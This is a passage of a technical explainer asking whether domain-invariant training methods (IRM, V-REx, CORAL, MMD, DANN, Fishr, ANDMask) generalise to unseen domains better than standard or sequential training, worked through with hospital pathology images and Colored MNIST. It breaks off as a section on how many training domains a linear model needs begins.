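# Do domain-invariant representations generalise to unseen domains better than standard sequential training?

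## What is being compared, and how it is tested

Standard machine learning theory assumes that a model will be used on data from the same source as its training data. That assumption often fails. When a hospital buys a new scanner or a wildlife survey moves its cameras, a model that worked well can begin to make mistakes. Domain generalisation looks for ways to train a model on several sources of data so that it also works on a source it was not trained on. One family of methods learns domain-invariant representations by pushing the model towards patterns that hold in every training source rather than only some. The alternative is to train in the ordinary way and rely on the variety of the data. The two approaches can be compared when all the data is available at once, or when the sources arrive one after another, a setting called continual learning.

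Suppose a classifier predicts whether small images of lymph node tissue contain a tumour. Hospitals A, B, C and D supply labelled images for training. Doctors then use the classifier at hospital E, which supplied none. A real example is Camelyon17-WILDS, one of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues collected in *WILDS* (2020) to study such changes of source. It contains 455,954 image patches from five hospitals. Each patch is 96 pixels square, and its label records whether pathologists marked any tumour in the central 32-by-32-pixel region.

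### Domains, shortcuts and representations

A domain, which many papers call an "environment", is one source of data with its own distribution. Here, each hospital is a domain. Koh and colleagues write $P_d$ for the distribution of domain $d$ over inputs $x$ (here, patches) and labels $y$ (tumour or no tumour). An unseen domain, or target domain, is used only in the final test, not for training or tuning. Hospital E is the unseen domain.

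*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) explains why histology images carry traces of the hospital they came from. Laboratories freeze tissue or fix it in formalin, and each method produces its own artefacts. The colour of the stain depends on its formula and how long the tissue sits in it. Scanners differ in calibration and resolution, and patients differ from one hospital to the next.

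Such a trace is harmless until it becomes a shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training domains but not in others. Suppose hospitals A and B treat most of the advanced cancers and both use a bluish stain. A model can then lower its training error by treating the tint as a sign of tumour, and it will misjudge healthy tissue at hospital E if E uses the same stain. Howard and colleagues compare this to a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. The traces persist in recent models. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the features of one pathology model, images from five Dutch hospitals clustered by hospital and not by tumour.

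*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) splits the model into two parts. A feature extractor $\Phi$ turns the image into a list of numbers, called the representation, and a classifier $w$ turns the representation into a prediction, so the whole model is $f(x) = w(\Phi(x))$. The representation is domain-invariant when some chosen statistic, such as the average of the features or their relation to the label, is the same in every training domain. Most invariance methods encourage this by adding to the loss an invariance penalty that grows when the statistic differs between domains.

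Ordinary training has no such term. Its formal name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far a prediction lies from the label. Any feature that lowers this average is welcome, shortcuts included. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives a small example in which one can calculate the damage:

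$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_2, \qquad X_2 = \beta Y + N_3,$$

where $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ are independent noise with variance 1. Read $X_1$ as a measure of cell shape, $Y$ as the severity of the disease, and $X_2$ as a colour measurement that follows severity with a strength $\beta$ that differs from hospital to hospital. Let $\beta$ be 10 at one training hospital and 20 at the other. The least-squares fit to the pooled data is then about $0.18X_1 + 0.054X_2$, and since $X_2$ takes values some twenty times as large as $X_1$, colour does most of the work. The fit has a mean squared error of about 0.18 on the training data, whereas a predictor that uses $X_1$ alone has an error of 1. Now move to a hospital where $\beta$ is −200. The colour term alone comes to roughly $-11Y$, which makes the fitted predictor worse than useless, while the error of the predictor that uses $X_1$ alone is still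 1. The training data did contain a warning, though. The relation between colour and severity differed between the two hospitals, and the relation between shape and severity did not. Invariance methods try to act on that warning, and the example also makes their price plain: they give up accuracy in the training domains.

### What "standard training" can mean

The phrase covers at least three procedures, and a comparison with one of them settles little about the others.

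Sequential fine-tuning means training on hospital A, then on B, then on C and D, each time using only the current hospital's images and no method to reduce forgetting. Privacy rules or storage limits can force a developer to train this way. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) call this setting domain-incremental learning because the problem and its possible answers stay the same while the context changes. They treat plain sequential training as the lower target that any serious method should beat.

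Sequential training with replay keeps a small store of examples from earlier hospitals and mixes them into training on the current one. In the hospital experiment in *Continual Learning of Domain-Invariant Representations*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2026) keep 5,000 of the roughly 340,000 patches from the training hospitals, or about 1.5 per cent.

Pooled ERM is ordinary training on the images of A, B, C and D together. This is what "standard training" means in the domain generalisation literature. In continual learning it usually serves as an upper target. Van de Ven and colleagues use it this way and call it joint training.

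The answer to the title question can differ for each of these because each has different weaknesses that an invariance method could correct. A model that has just finished fine-tuning on hospital D may have lost much of what it learned at A. If an invariance method that uses stored examples beats it, the improvement may come from those examples rather than from the invariance. A fair comparison for such a method is replay with the same stored examples, the same amount of training and equally careful tuning, so that any remaining difference comes from the invariance terms. Janetzky and colleagues add two such terms to replay: a penalty, and an alignment loss that keeps statistics of the replayed examples near the values stored when the model learned their domain.

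Pooled ERM is a harder baseline to beat. Images from all four hospitals enter every stage of training, so a shortcut that works at A and misleads at B immediately raises the average loss. Ordinary training therefore already discourages some shortcuts, and the penalty must improve on that. If the invariance method also has to be trained sequentially, it has far less data available than pooled ERM. It could therefore outperform sequential fine-tuning, match replay and do worse than pooled ERM without contradiction, so it matters which baseline an experiment includes. Janetzky and colleagues, for instance, use as their upper reference a specialised representation-learning method with access to all training domains, rather than plain pooled ERM.

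### Forgetting and backward transfer

Forgetting is the loss of accuracy on earlier domains after training on later ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced a measure of it that is now in common use. Let $T$ be the number of training domains, and let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on test data from domain $j$ after the model has finished training on domain $i$. Backward transfer is

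$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\big).$$

Each term is the final accuracy on a domain minus the accuracy just after the model learned it. Suppose the tumour classifier scores 94, 92 and 95 per cent on hospitals A, B and C right after training on each, and 85, 88 and 94 per cent after training on D. The differences are −9, −4 and −1, and backward transfer is their average, about −4.7 percentage points. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive value would mean that training on later hospitals had improved the model's accuracy on earlier ones.

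Not every paper follows this convention. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) uses the same name for the average of the later accuracies, without the subtraction, so its figure cannot fall below zero however much a model forgets. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports "negative backward transfer", which reverses the sign, so lower is better. Comparing numbers from different papers therefore requires checking each paper's formula.

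The formula does not include hospital E. A classifier could learn and keep a separate shortcut for each of A, B, C and D, and so show no forgetting, but still fail at E.

### The held-out-domain test

In the usual continual-learning test, researchers train a model on hospitals A to D in order and measure its accuracy on new images from those same hospitals. The held-out-domain test uses images from hospital E instead, and no data from E is used before the test. Janetzky and colleagues apply this test to sequential training. They train a model on four Camelyon17 hospitals one at a time and test it on about 85,000 patches from the fifth. They keep no separate test images for the four training hospitals, so they measure accuracy there on images the model trained on, which is a less demanding test than the usual continual-learning one. When all domains are available together, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz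 hide each domain in turn, train on the rest and average the results over the hidden domains.

Continual learning has one measure that is close to accuracy on an unseen domain. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define forward transfer as a model's accuracy on the next domain in the sequence before it trains on that domain, minus the accuracy of an untrained model. This differs from a test on an unseen domain because the model later trains on the domain being measured.

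Howard and colleagues recommend keeping all of a hospital's images on one side of the split between training and test data. If a developer instead shuffles all the images and sets some aside, every hospital appears on both sides, and a model that has learned the hospitals' signatures scores well for the wrong reason. The standard split of Camelyon17-WILDS, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes it, allows testing on both the training hospitals and a new one. The training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals. One test set has 33,560 further patches from the same slides, and another has 85,054 patches from ten slides at a different hospital. The difference between the two scores estimates how much performance drops when the hospital changes. The second score is less reliable than the number of patches suggests, because they all come from ten slides at a single hospital,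 and results at another hospital may be quite different.

Arjovsky judges a model by its performance in the worst domain it might meet, $\max_e R^e(f)$, where $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss of model $f$ in domain $e$. But experiments usually measure average accuracy on one or a few held-out domains. If those domains differ only slightly from the training domains, a method designed for the worst case may not improve accuracy.

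### Choosing settings without the unseen domain

Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, when to stop training, and the strength of the penalty. For one of their methods, Janetzky and colleagues search over penalty weights from 0.1 to 100,000. If researchers try twenty settings and keep the one that does best at hospital E, they have used E to select the model, so E is no longer unseen. No developer could count on the resulting accuracy in practice, because nobody has labelled images from E before deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that readers may also credit the algorithm with a gain that came from uneven tuning. They call a domain generalisation method incomplete without a specified way to choose its settings.

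Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three ways of selecting a model. The simplest sets aside some images from every training hospital (A to D) and keeps the model that does best on them. This assumes that the unseen hospital, E, resembles A to D. It can also work against invariance methods, because a shortcut that works in the training images also works in the images set aside, so the procedure can favour a model that uses it. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without A and tests on A, does the same for B, C and D, picks the settings with the best average, and then retrains on all four. This imitates the real task more closely if E comes from the same population of hospitals, but it multiplies the computation and requires the hospitals' data to be in one place. The third way uses labelled data from E. They call it an oracle, limit it to twenty queries per method, and do not accept it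 as a valid benchmark.

For sequential training, Janetzky and colleagues set aside a fifth of each training hospital's images to choose among twenty random settings, and repeat the process three times. They use no images from hospital E to make this choice. The procedure seems to require keeping validation images from earlier hospitals until the end, which a strict ban on keeping old data would forbid.

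### Generalisation is not adaptation

Suppose hospital E sends the developer 10,000 unlabelled images before the classifier goes into use. The developer can compare them with the training images and adjust the model to E's scanner and stain, which is called domain adaptation. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines adaptation as fitting a model to a particular target domain, usually with unlabelled data from it, and domain generalisation as training without access to any target samples. The two fields share many techniques, such as matching the distribution of features between domains, so a result from one is easily misapplied to the other. A method that adapts well using E's images may still perform poorly without them.

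Continual learning also differs from adaptation in its aim. According to *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification*, adaptation concentrates on good performance in the new domain, while continual learning must preserve performance in the old ones too.

### Why invariance might help, and why it might not

The argument for invariance is based on causation. A new scanner or stain changes the colours of an image, but not which cell shapes mark a tumour. Arjovsky treats such changes as interventions, which alter one part of the process that produces the data and leave the rest alone. If a feature causes the label, the probability of the label given that feature should stay the same under interventions elsewhere in the process, including those not yet seen. Developers cannot observe causes directly in an image, but they can check whether a relation stays the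 same from hospital to hospital and use that stability as a clue to causation. The methods therefore need several training domains, because developers cannot tell a stable relation from a local one with data from a single hospital. Janetzky and colleagues make the same case for medicine and manufacturing, where biological and physical mechanisms persist while measurement conditions change.

A relation that is stable across the training domains may not be stable elsewhere. Developers can check the first kind of stability, but according to Arjovsky, nobody can verify invariance across all the domains a model might meet without further assumptions. Filiot and colleagues report that three of the five Dutch hospitals mentioned above digitised their slides on the same model of scanner, while the other two each used a different one. If a model is trained on those three, any quirk of that scanner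 that happens to go with tumours may look invariant until the model is tested on images from another hospital. A penalty may also discard something useful, since a relation that varies a little between hospitals can still help at most of them. By Arjovsky's own account, pooled ERM is essentially the best one can do if future hospitals come from the same population as the training hospitals, average error is what counts, and the developer knows nothing else about how hospitals differ.

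## How invariance objectives change training

Invariance methods differ mainly in what they hold equal across the training domains. This can be the loss, the best classifier, the distribution of the features, or the gradients, which determine how training changes each of the model's weights. As a result, one method can remove a shortcut that another leaves untouched. A small problem with two features, colour and shape, shows how.

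### Colour against shape

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built a task called Colored MNIST from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 form one class and digits from 5 to 9 the other. The team swapped the labels of a random quarter of the images, so shape agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time in every domain. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in one training domain, 80 per cent in the other and only 10 per cent in the unseen domain.

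Consider one model that follows colour alone and another that follows shape alone.

| Model follows | Error in the 90 per cent domain | Error in the 80 per cent domain | Mean training error | Variance of the two errors | Accuracy in the unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 10% | 20% | 15% | 0.0025 | 10% |
| Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 75% |

ERM minimises the mean error, so it selects colour. A model given both features still minimises training error by always following colour, because when colour and shape disagree, colour is right more often in both training domains. Judging models by their worst training domain also favours colour, since the colour model's worst error is 20 per cent and the shape model's is 25 per cent. The only sign in training that colour is unreliable is that the colour model's error differs between the two domains.

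### Equal losses: V-REx

V-REx, a method from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), acts on exactly that sign. It adds the variance of the domain losses to the ordinary loss:

$$\bar R(f) + \beta\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{e=1}^{T}\big(R^e(f)-\bar R(f)\big)^2, \qquad \bar R(f)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{e=1}^{T}R^e(f).$$

Here $R^e(f)$ is the risk (average loss) of model $f$ in training domain $e$, $T$ is the number of training domains, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives ERM. If we use the error rate as the loss, the colour model scores $0.15 + 0.0025\beta$ and the shape model scores 0.25 for any $\beta$, so the two are equal at $\beta = 0.10/0.0025 = 40$. When $\beta$ is above 40, the method selects the shape model, and accuracy in the unseen domain rises from 10 per cent to 75 per cent.

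The threshold of 40 depends on how the losses are defined and combined. The published formula adds the domain losses instead of averaging them, which raises the threshold to 80 in this example. Real classifiers also train on a smooth loss, usually the log loss, so the model can reduce the penalty by using colour with less confidence, which brings the two losses closer together. With the log loss and the averaged formula, a colour model that can do this scores better than the shape model until $\beta$ is about 45.

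The "extrapolation" in the method's name assumes that the unseen domain differs from the training domains in the same way as they differ from each other, but by more. The colour model's error rises by ten points each time the agreement between colour and label falls by ten points. Its error of 0.9 in the unseen domain equals $-7 \times 0.1 + 8 \times 0.2$, a weighted sum of the training errors in which the weights add up to one but one of them is negative. A mixture of the training domains with only positive weights could not push the error past 20 per cent. If the training losses are equal, every sum whose weights add up to one has the same value, however extreme the weights, so under the method's assumption the loss in the unseen domain should be the same too.

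Too strong a penalty reduces accuracy, since a model can equalise its losses by doing worse in the easier domain. As $\beta$ grows without limit, only equality matters. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that the method does not distinguish a domain the model has learned badly from one with noisy labels, and so can force equally bad predictions in every domain. Suppose the 80 per cent domain had slightly noisier labels, so that predictions from shape were wrong 30 per cent of the time there and 25 per cent in the other domain. A coin toss is wrong half the time in both, so its error has no variance. V-REx would then select colour for penalty weights below about 67, shape for weights between 67 and 360, and the coin toss above that, and the developer could not tell from the formula alone which weights would select shape.

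### One best classifier for every domain: IRM

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) came a year earlier and places its condition on the classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible one in every training domain at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

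The symbol $w\circ\Phi$ means the classifier applied to the representation, and $\bar w$ ranges over all the classifiers that could replace $w$. For the squared loss and the log loss, the condition means that the average label for a given value of the representation is the same in every domain where that value occurs. Colour does not meet this condition, because the odds that a digit has the label its colour suggests are 9 to 1 in one training domain and 4 to 1 in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. Shape meets it, since the odds for the label it suggests are 3 to 1 in every domain.

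This is a two-level problem. Every candidate for $\Phi$ calls for a separate training run in each domain to find the best classifier there, and a neural network goes through thousands of candidates as it trains. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

$\Phi$ is now the whole model and outputs the prediction itself. The classifier $w$ is now a single number, fixed at 1.0, that multiplies this output, hence the name "dummy". The gradient $\nabla_w R^e$ measures how the loss in domain $e$ would change if all the outputs were scaled slightly up or down. When it is zero, a small rescaling does not improve the loss in that domain. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

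With the log loss, the colour model's best single confidence for the pooled data is 85 per cent, or outputs of plus or minus 1.73 on the log-odds scale. This is too low for the 90 per cent domain, where the gradient is −0.087, and too high for the 80 per cent domain, where it is +0.087. ERM stops there because the gradients sum to zero, but the penalty squares each gradient first, so each domain adds 0.0075 before weighting. A shape model with a confidence of 75 per cent has a gradient of zero in both domains and so incurs no penalty.

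The classifier $w$ is frozen because the model could otherwise shrink the representation $\Phi$ and enlarge $w$ to match, which would push the penalty towards zero without changing any predictions. Fixing $w$ does not limit what the model can predict, since a flexible $\Phi$ can absorb any change to $w$. Arjovsky and colleagues also considered a more obvious penalty, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each domain. In a small linear example, this distance jumps at the invariant solution and falls towards zero as the model relies more on the shortcut, so gradient descent would move towards the shortcut. The gradient penalty is smooth at the invariant solution. To estimate it without bias, they multiply gradients from two separate batches of the same domain, because squaring one noisy gradient would overstate it.

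A model that outputs zero for every image also has zero penalty, because scaling zero changes nothing. In the colour problem, the ordinary loss term rules out this empty model, since its log loss is 0.69 in each domain and the shape model's is 0.56. In practice, though, the relation between shape and label differs a little between domains by chance in any finite dataset. The shape model therefore has a small penalty, and a large enough $\lambda$ gives the empty model the lower total loss. Arjovsky and colleagues point out a related danger for simple models. If the label is the square of a single input whose spread differs between domains, the only invariant linear predictor is the constant zero, so strict invariance discards the one input that causes the label. For small models, they suggest lowering $\lambda$, which moves training back towards ERM.

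The dummy classifier is also a weak test of invariance. It tests only the effect of rescaling the classifier, so a model can pass without being fully invariant. The proofs about IRM address how much this matters.

IRM and V-REx respond to different changes between domains. If hospitals differ only in which images they see, and the relation between image and label is the same everywhere, the full image is an invariant representation. IRM then adds nothing to ERM, while V-REx still gives more weight to the hospital with the higher loss. IRM has the advantage instead when a numerical target is noisier in some domains than in others, because noise raises the losses that V-REx compares but doesn't change the average labels that IRM compares.

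### Features with the same distribution: CORAL, MMD and DANN

An older family of methods compares the representations themselves. Most began in domain adaptation, but domain generalisation applies them between training domains.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, matches covariances, which record how much each feature varies and how features vary together. *Deep CORAL* (2016) turned it into a loss for neural networks, which *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives as

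$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\big\|C_A-C_B\big\|_F^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the covariance matrices of the features in domains A and B, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The version that Janetzky and colleagues use also matches the average of each feature. But two distributions can have the same averages and covariances and still look quite different, a limit that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges.

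Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) goes further. It first sends each feature vector $z$ through a map $\varphi$ into a much larger space and then compares averages there:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(A,B)=\Big\|\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i=1}^{n_A}\varphi(z_i^A)-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j=1}^{n_B}\varphi(z_j^B)\Big\|^2,$$

with $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers of examples. In practice one never computes $\varphi$ in full. A kernel, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are, supplies all the products the formula needs. The average of $\varphi(z)$ is the kernel mean embedding of the domain. With a kernel from the class called universal, the discrepancy between two distributions is zero only if they are identical, as *Domain Adaptive Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) explains. This power comes with another setting to choose, since *Associative Domain Adaptation* (2017) notes that the user must pick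 the kernel and its width. For several training domains, *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) computes the discrepancy for every pair and adds it to the classification loss with a weight.

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), use no fixed statistic. A second classifier $D$ learns to guess the domain from the features, and the feature extractor learns to make that guess fail:

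$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\max_{D}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)-\lambda\sum_e L^e(D\circ\Phi).$$

$L^e$ is the loss of $D$ when it predicts the domain of examples from $e$. With $N$ training domains, it is an ordinary $N$-class classification loss, as in *Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019). The gradient reversal layer from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) lets $D$ and the feature extractor train in a single pass. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back, so the step that improves $D$ makes the features less informative about the domain. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) applies this method to training domains alone. Training can become unstable when an outlier produces a very large gradient, and *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020)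 describes capping the gradient as a remedy.

None of these three methods solves the colour problem. If both labels are equally common, half of the digits in each training domain are red. A representation that records only colour then has the same distribution in both domains, so all three penalties are at their minimum. A representation that records both colour and shape does incur a CORAL penalty, because the two features have a correlation of 0.4 in the 90 per cent domain and 0.3 in the other. But the model can remove that penalty by dropping either feature, and the ordinary loss favours dropping shape. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, attribute the failure to the penalty ignoring the label. Matching the features separately within each class would penalise the use of colour here. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, however, that approach fails when the mix of digits differs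 between domains, even though shape predicts the label as well as before.

The missing label causes a second problem, which grows with the strength of the penalty. Suppose 50 per cent of patches at hospital A and 90 per cent at hospital B contain tumour. If the features have the same distribution at both, the model must predict tumour equally often at both, so its error rates at A and B add up to at least 40 percentage points. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same shares for a labelled domain and a new one, and state that accuracy in the new domain can be at most 20 per cent. That figure looks like a slip, because a model that predicts the positive class half the time, where 90 per cent of cases are positive, can be right in up to 60 per cent of cases. Their point still holds with the corrected figure, because in their example ordinary training on the labelled domain would have generalised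 to the new one without any matching.

### Gradients that agree: Fishr and ANDMask

Gradients depend on the label, so methods that compare them avoid this blindness. Fishr, the method of Ramé and colleagues, compares how much the gradients of individual examples disagree within each domain. Let $g_i^e$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ of domain $e$ with respect to the model's weights, $\bar g^e$ the average of these gradients, and $n_e$ the number of examples. The variance and the penalty are

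$$v^e=\frac{1}{n_e-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\big(g_i^e-\bar g^e\big)^2,\qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{e=1}^{T}\big\|v^e-\bar v\big\|^2,$$

where the square in $v^e$ applies to each weight separately and $\bar v$ is the average of $v^e$ over the domains. The training loss is the mean domain loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty. For the colour model above, with the output scale as its only weight, the gradient variance is 0.27 in the 90 per cent domain and 0.48 in the 80 per cent domain. For the shape model it is 0.23 in both.

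Fishr matches gradient variances because they approximate the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from their final values. If the loss around a solution is flat at hospital A and steep at hospital B, then many models that look equally good at A are bad at B, and the solution probably combines separate rules for the two hospitals. Calculating the curvature of a large network directly takes too much computation. On the coloured digits, Ramé and colleagues found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between gradient variances and the diagonal of the curvature matrix, where 1 would mean the same direction. They concede that theory does not fully justify the approximation. They also show that one component of the penalty, for the classifier's bias term, is a difference between the domains' mean squared errors, so Fishr includes a term similar to the V-REx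 penalty.

A high $\lambda$ can make the model underfit. Partly for this reason, Ramé and colleagues turn the penalty on only after a period of ordinary training, as in IRM and V-REx. The model first learns predictive features, and the penalty then selects among them. For larger networks, they compute gradients only in the final classifier, because per-example gradients for the whole feature extractor did not fit in memory. A running average over past batches smooths the variances, but how quickly it updates must also be tuned.

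ANDMask adds nothing to the loss. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, start from the observation that averaging gradients works like a logical "or": a pattern that helps in one domain moves the weights even if it does nothing elsewhere. They replace this with an "and". For each weight $j$, let $g_j^e$ now be the gradient of the average loss in domain $e$. The update is

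$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j-\eta\,m_j\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{e=1}^{T} g_j^e,\qquad m_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \big|\sum_e \mathrm{sign}(g_j^e)\big|\ge\tau T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the value of the weight, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\tau$ a threshold between 0 and 1. With four hospitals, $\tau=1$ requires all four signs to agree and $\tau=0.5$ accepts three out of four. If two domains have gradients of +0.9 and −0.1, ordinary training moves the weight by their average, while ANDMask leaves it where it is.

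Parascandolo and colleagues illustrate the idea with two second-hand chess books. One has arrows drawn by a previous owner that give away the solutions, and the other has the solutions written in by hand. Each shortcut works in only one book, so the mask blocks both, leaving only chess itself to learn. The colour shortcut differs because colour predicts the label in both training domains, though with different strength. In an untrained model, the gradients from both domains therefore have the same sign and increase its reliance on colour. If the model can adjust only the colour weight, the signs differ only once its confidence in the label that colour predicts exceeds 80 per cent. So the mask limits the model's reliance on colour without eliminating it.

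Requiring strict agreement also slows learning. For purely random gradients, Parascandolo and colleagues prove that the masked step shrinks exponentially with the number of domains, while the averaged step shrinks much more slowly. This helps when the gradients are only noise, but the mask may also block a useful signal hidden by noise. Under full agreement, a zero gradient in a single domain freezes a weight. Ramé and colleagues add that the mask doesn't account for the size of gradients and creates dead zones, where training stalls although the loss could still fall.

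### Why the methods need several domains at once

All these formulas assume that each update draws on images from several training domains. With images from only one domain, the methods reduce to ordinary training, because the variance in V-REx is zero, Fishr compares the domain with itself, CORAL and MMD have no pair of domains to compare, the domain classifier in DANN has only one possible answer, and ANDMask lets every non-zero gradient through.

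IRMv1 also needs the domains together, even though it computes its penalty for each one separately, because the penalty works only when one model has to satisfy all of them at once. If the colour model is trained on the 90 per cent domain alone, it settles at a confidence of 90 per cent, where the gradient is zero. If it is then trained on the 80 per cent domain, it settles at 80 per cent, where the gradient is again zero, so the domains never conflict in a way that would expose the model's reliance on colour. Janetzky and colleagues note more generally that the original methods assume joint access to the training domains. A developer who receives data from one hospital after another must therefore keep statistics or examples from the earlier ones to make any of these comparisons.

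### Two changes to the mechanism from 2025

Recent work has altered the penalties without removing this need. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, build on an earlier finding that the IRMv1 penalty is a form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes that is common in image restoration. Here the function is the loss, and it changes as the classifier $w$ varies from domain to domain. Their objective is

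$$\min_{\Phi}\max_{\Psi}\;\mathbb{E}_w\big[R(w\circ\Phi)\big]+\lambda(\Psi,\Phi)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_w\big[\,|\nabla_w R(w\circ\Phi)|\,\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is an average over the classifiers that represent the domains. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them up, while this version averages their absolute values and squares the result. Take gradients of 0.2 and 0.2 in one case and 0 and 0.4 in another. The mean of the squares is 0.04 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, but the new penalty is 0.04 in both, so a single domain that stands out counts for less.

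The other change is to how the weight $\lambda$ is set. Instead of choosing it by hand, Wang and colleagues use a second set of parameters, $\Psi$, to set it during training. $\Psi$ is trained to raise the penalty, while the feature extractor is trained to lower the total loss. This does not fully remove the need for tuning. Because the penalty is never negative, raising it always means raising $\lambda$, so the final strength depends on the limits placed on $\Psi$, its learning rate and when training stops.

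Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, treat most of the methods above as parts of one scheme. They classify IRM and ANDMask as matching the first derivatives of the loss across domains, and Fishr and CORAL as matching the second derivatives. CORAL fits this description for a linear classifier with the squared loss. The second derivative is then, up to a constant, the matrix of average products between features, which is the same for domains with equal means and covariances. The labels appear only in the first derivative, which CORAL does not match. Their own method, closed-form moment alignment, matches both derivatives. It calculates them for the final classifier by formula, whereas earlier methods relied on repeated passes through the network or on sampling. Users can choose between a faster calculation that takes more memory and a slower one that takes less.

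The argument that this should help in an unseen domain assumes that the unseen domain is a mixture of the training domains, which Chen and colleagues consider a mild assumption. The colour problem violates it, because no mixture of domains where colour predicts the label correctly 90 and 80 per cent of the time produces one where it does so 10 per cent of the time.

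## What has been proved about invariance and unseen domains

Arjovsky's goal is the lowest possible loss in the worst domain a model might meet, including hospitals where the shortcut reverses. The paper that introduced IRM did not prove that its objective achieves this goal. Later work found conditions under which it does, and many simple cases in which IRM performs no better than ERM, or worse.

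### When invariance is optimal

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, divide the input into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The relation between $X_1$ and the label never changes, and everything else may change without limit. The set $\mathcal E$ of possible domains therefore contains every distribution for which

$$P^e(Y\mid X_1)=P(Y\mid X_1).$$

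If $X_1$ is cell shape and $X_2$ is colour, $\mathcal E$ includes hospitals where colour predicts tumours perfectly, not at all, or in reverse. A predictor that relies on colour can therefore fail in some of these hospitals. Under squared loss, predicting the average label given shape, $\mathbb E[Y\mid X_1]$, gives the lowest worst-case loss.

Let $\mathcal I_{\mathrm{tr}}$ be the set of representations $\Phi$ for which the distribution of the label given $\Phi(X)$ is the same in every training domain. This is slightly stricter than the equal average labels of the original IRM. Toyota and Fukumizu prove that

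$$\arg\min_{\Phi\in\mathcal I_{\mathrm{tr}},\,w}\ \sum_{e\ \text{in training}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\ \subset\ \arg\min_f\ \max_{e\in\mathcal E}R^e(f).$$

In words, every solution of the IRM problem also minimises the worst loss over all domains, seen and unseen. For the squared loss they need four conditions:

- Every representation that is invariant across the training domains is invariant across all of $\mathcal E$.
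- The training domains together cover all values of $X_1$.
- The representation has more dimensions than $X_1$.
- The probability density of the label given $X_1$ is continuous.

For classification with the log loss, the continuity condition is replaced by the requirement that at least two labels be possible for every value of $X_1$. This excludes a task in which cell shape fully determines the diagnosis.

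The result depends most on the condition on invariant representations, which assumes that the training domains have already exposed every shortcut. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that this condition does not hold in general. Earlier work had found training domains that satisfy it in simple linear models, but they know of no such result for their more general setting. They also assume unlimited data and an exact solution of the two-level problem, and they do not analyse IRMv1. Under these assumptions, invariance has an advantage over ERM, which has no comparable guarantee over such a wide set of domains.

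### How many domains a linear model needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many training domains it takes to expose the shortcuts. In their model, nature first draws a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, with the same probabilities in every domain, and then two groups of features:

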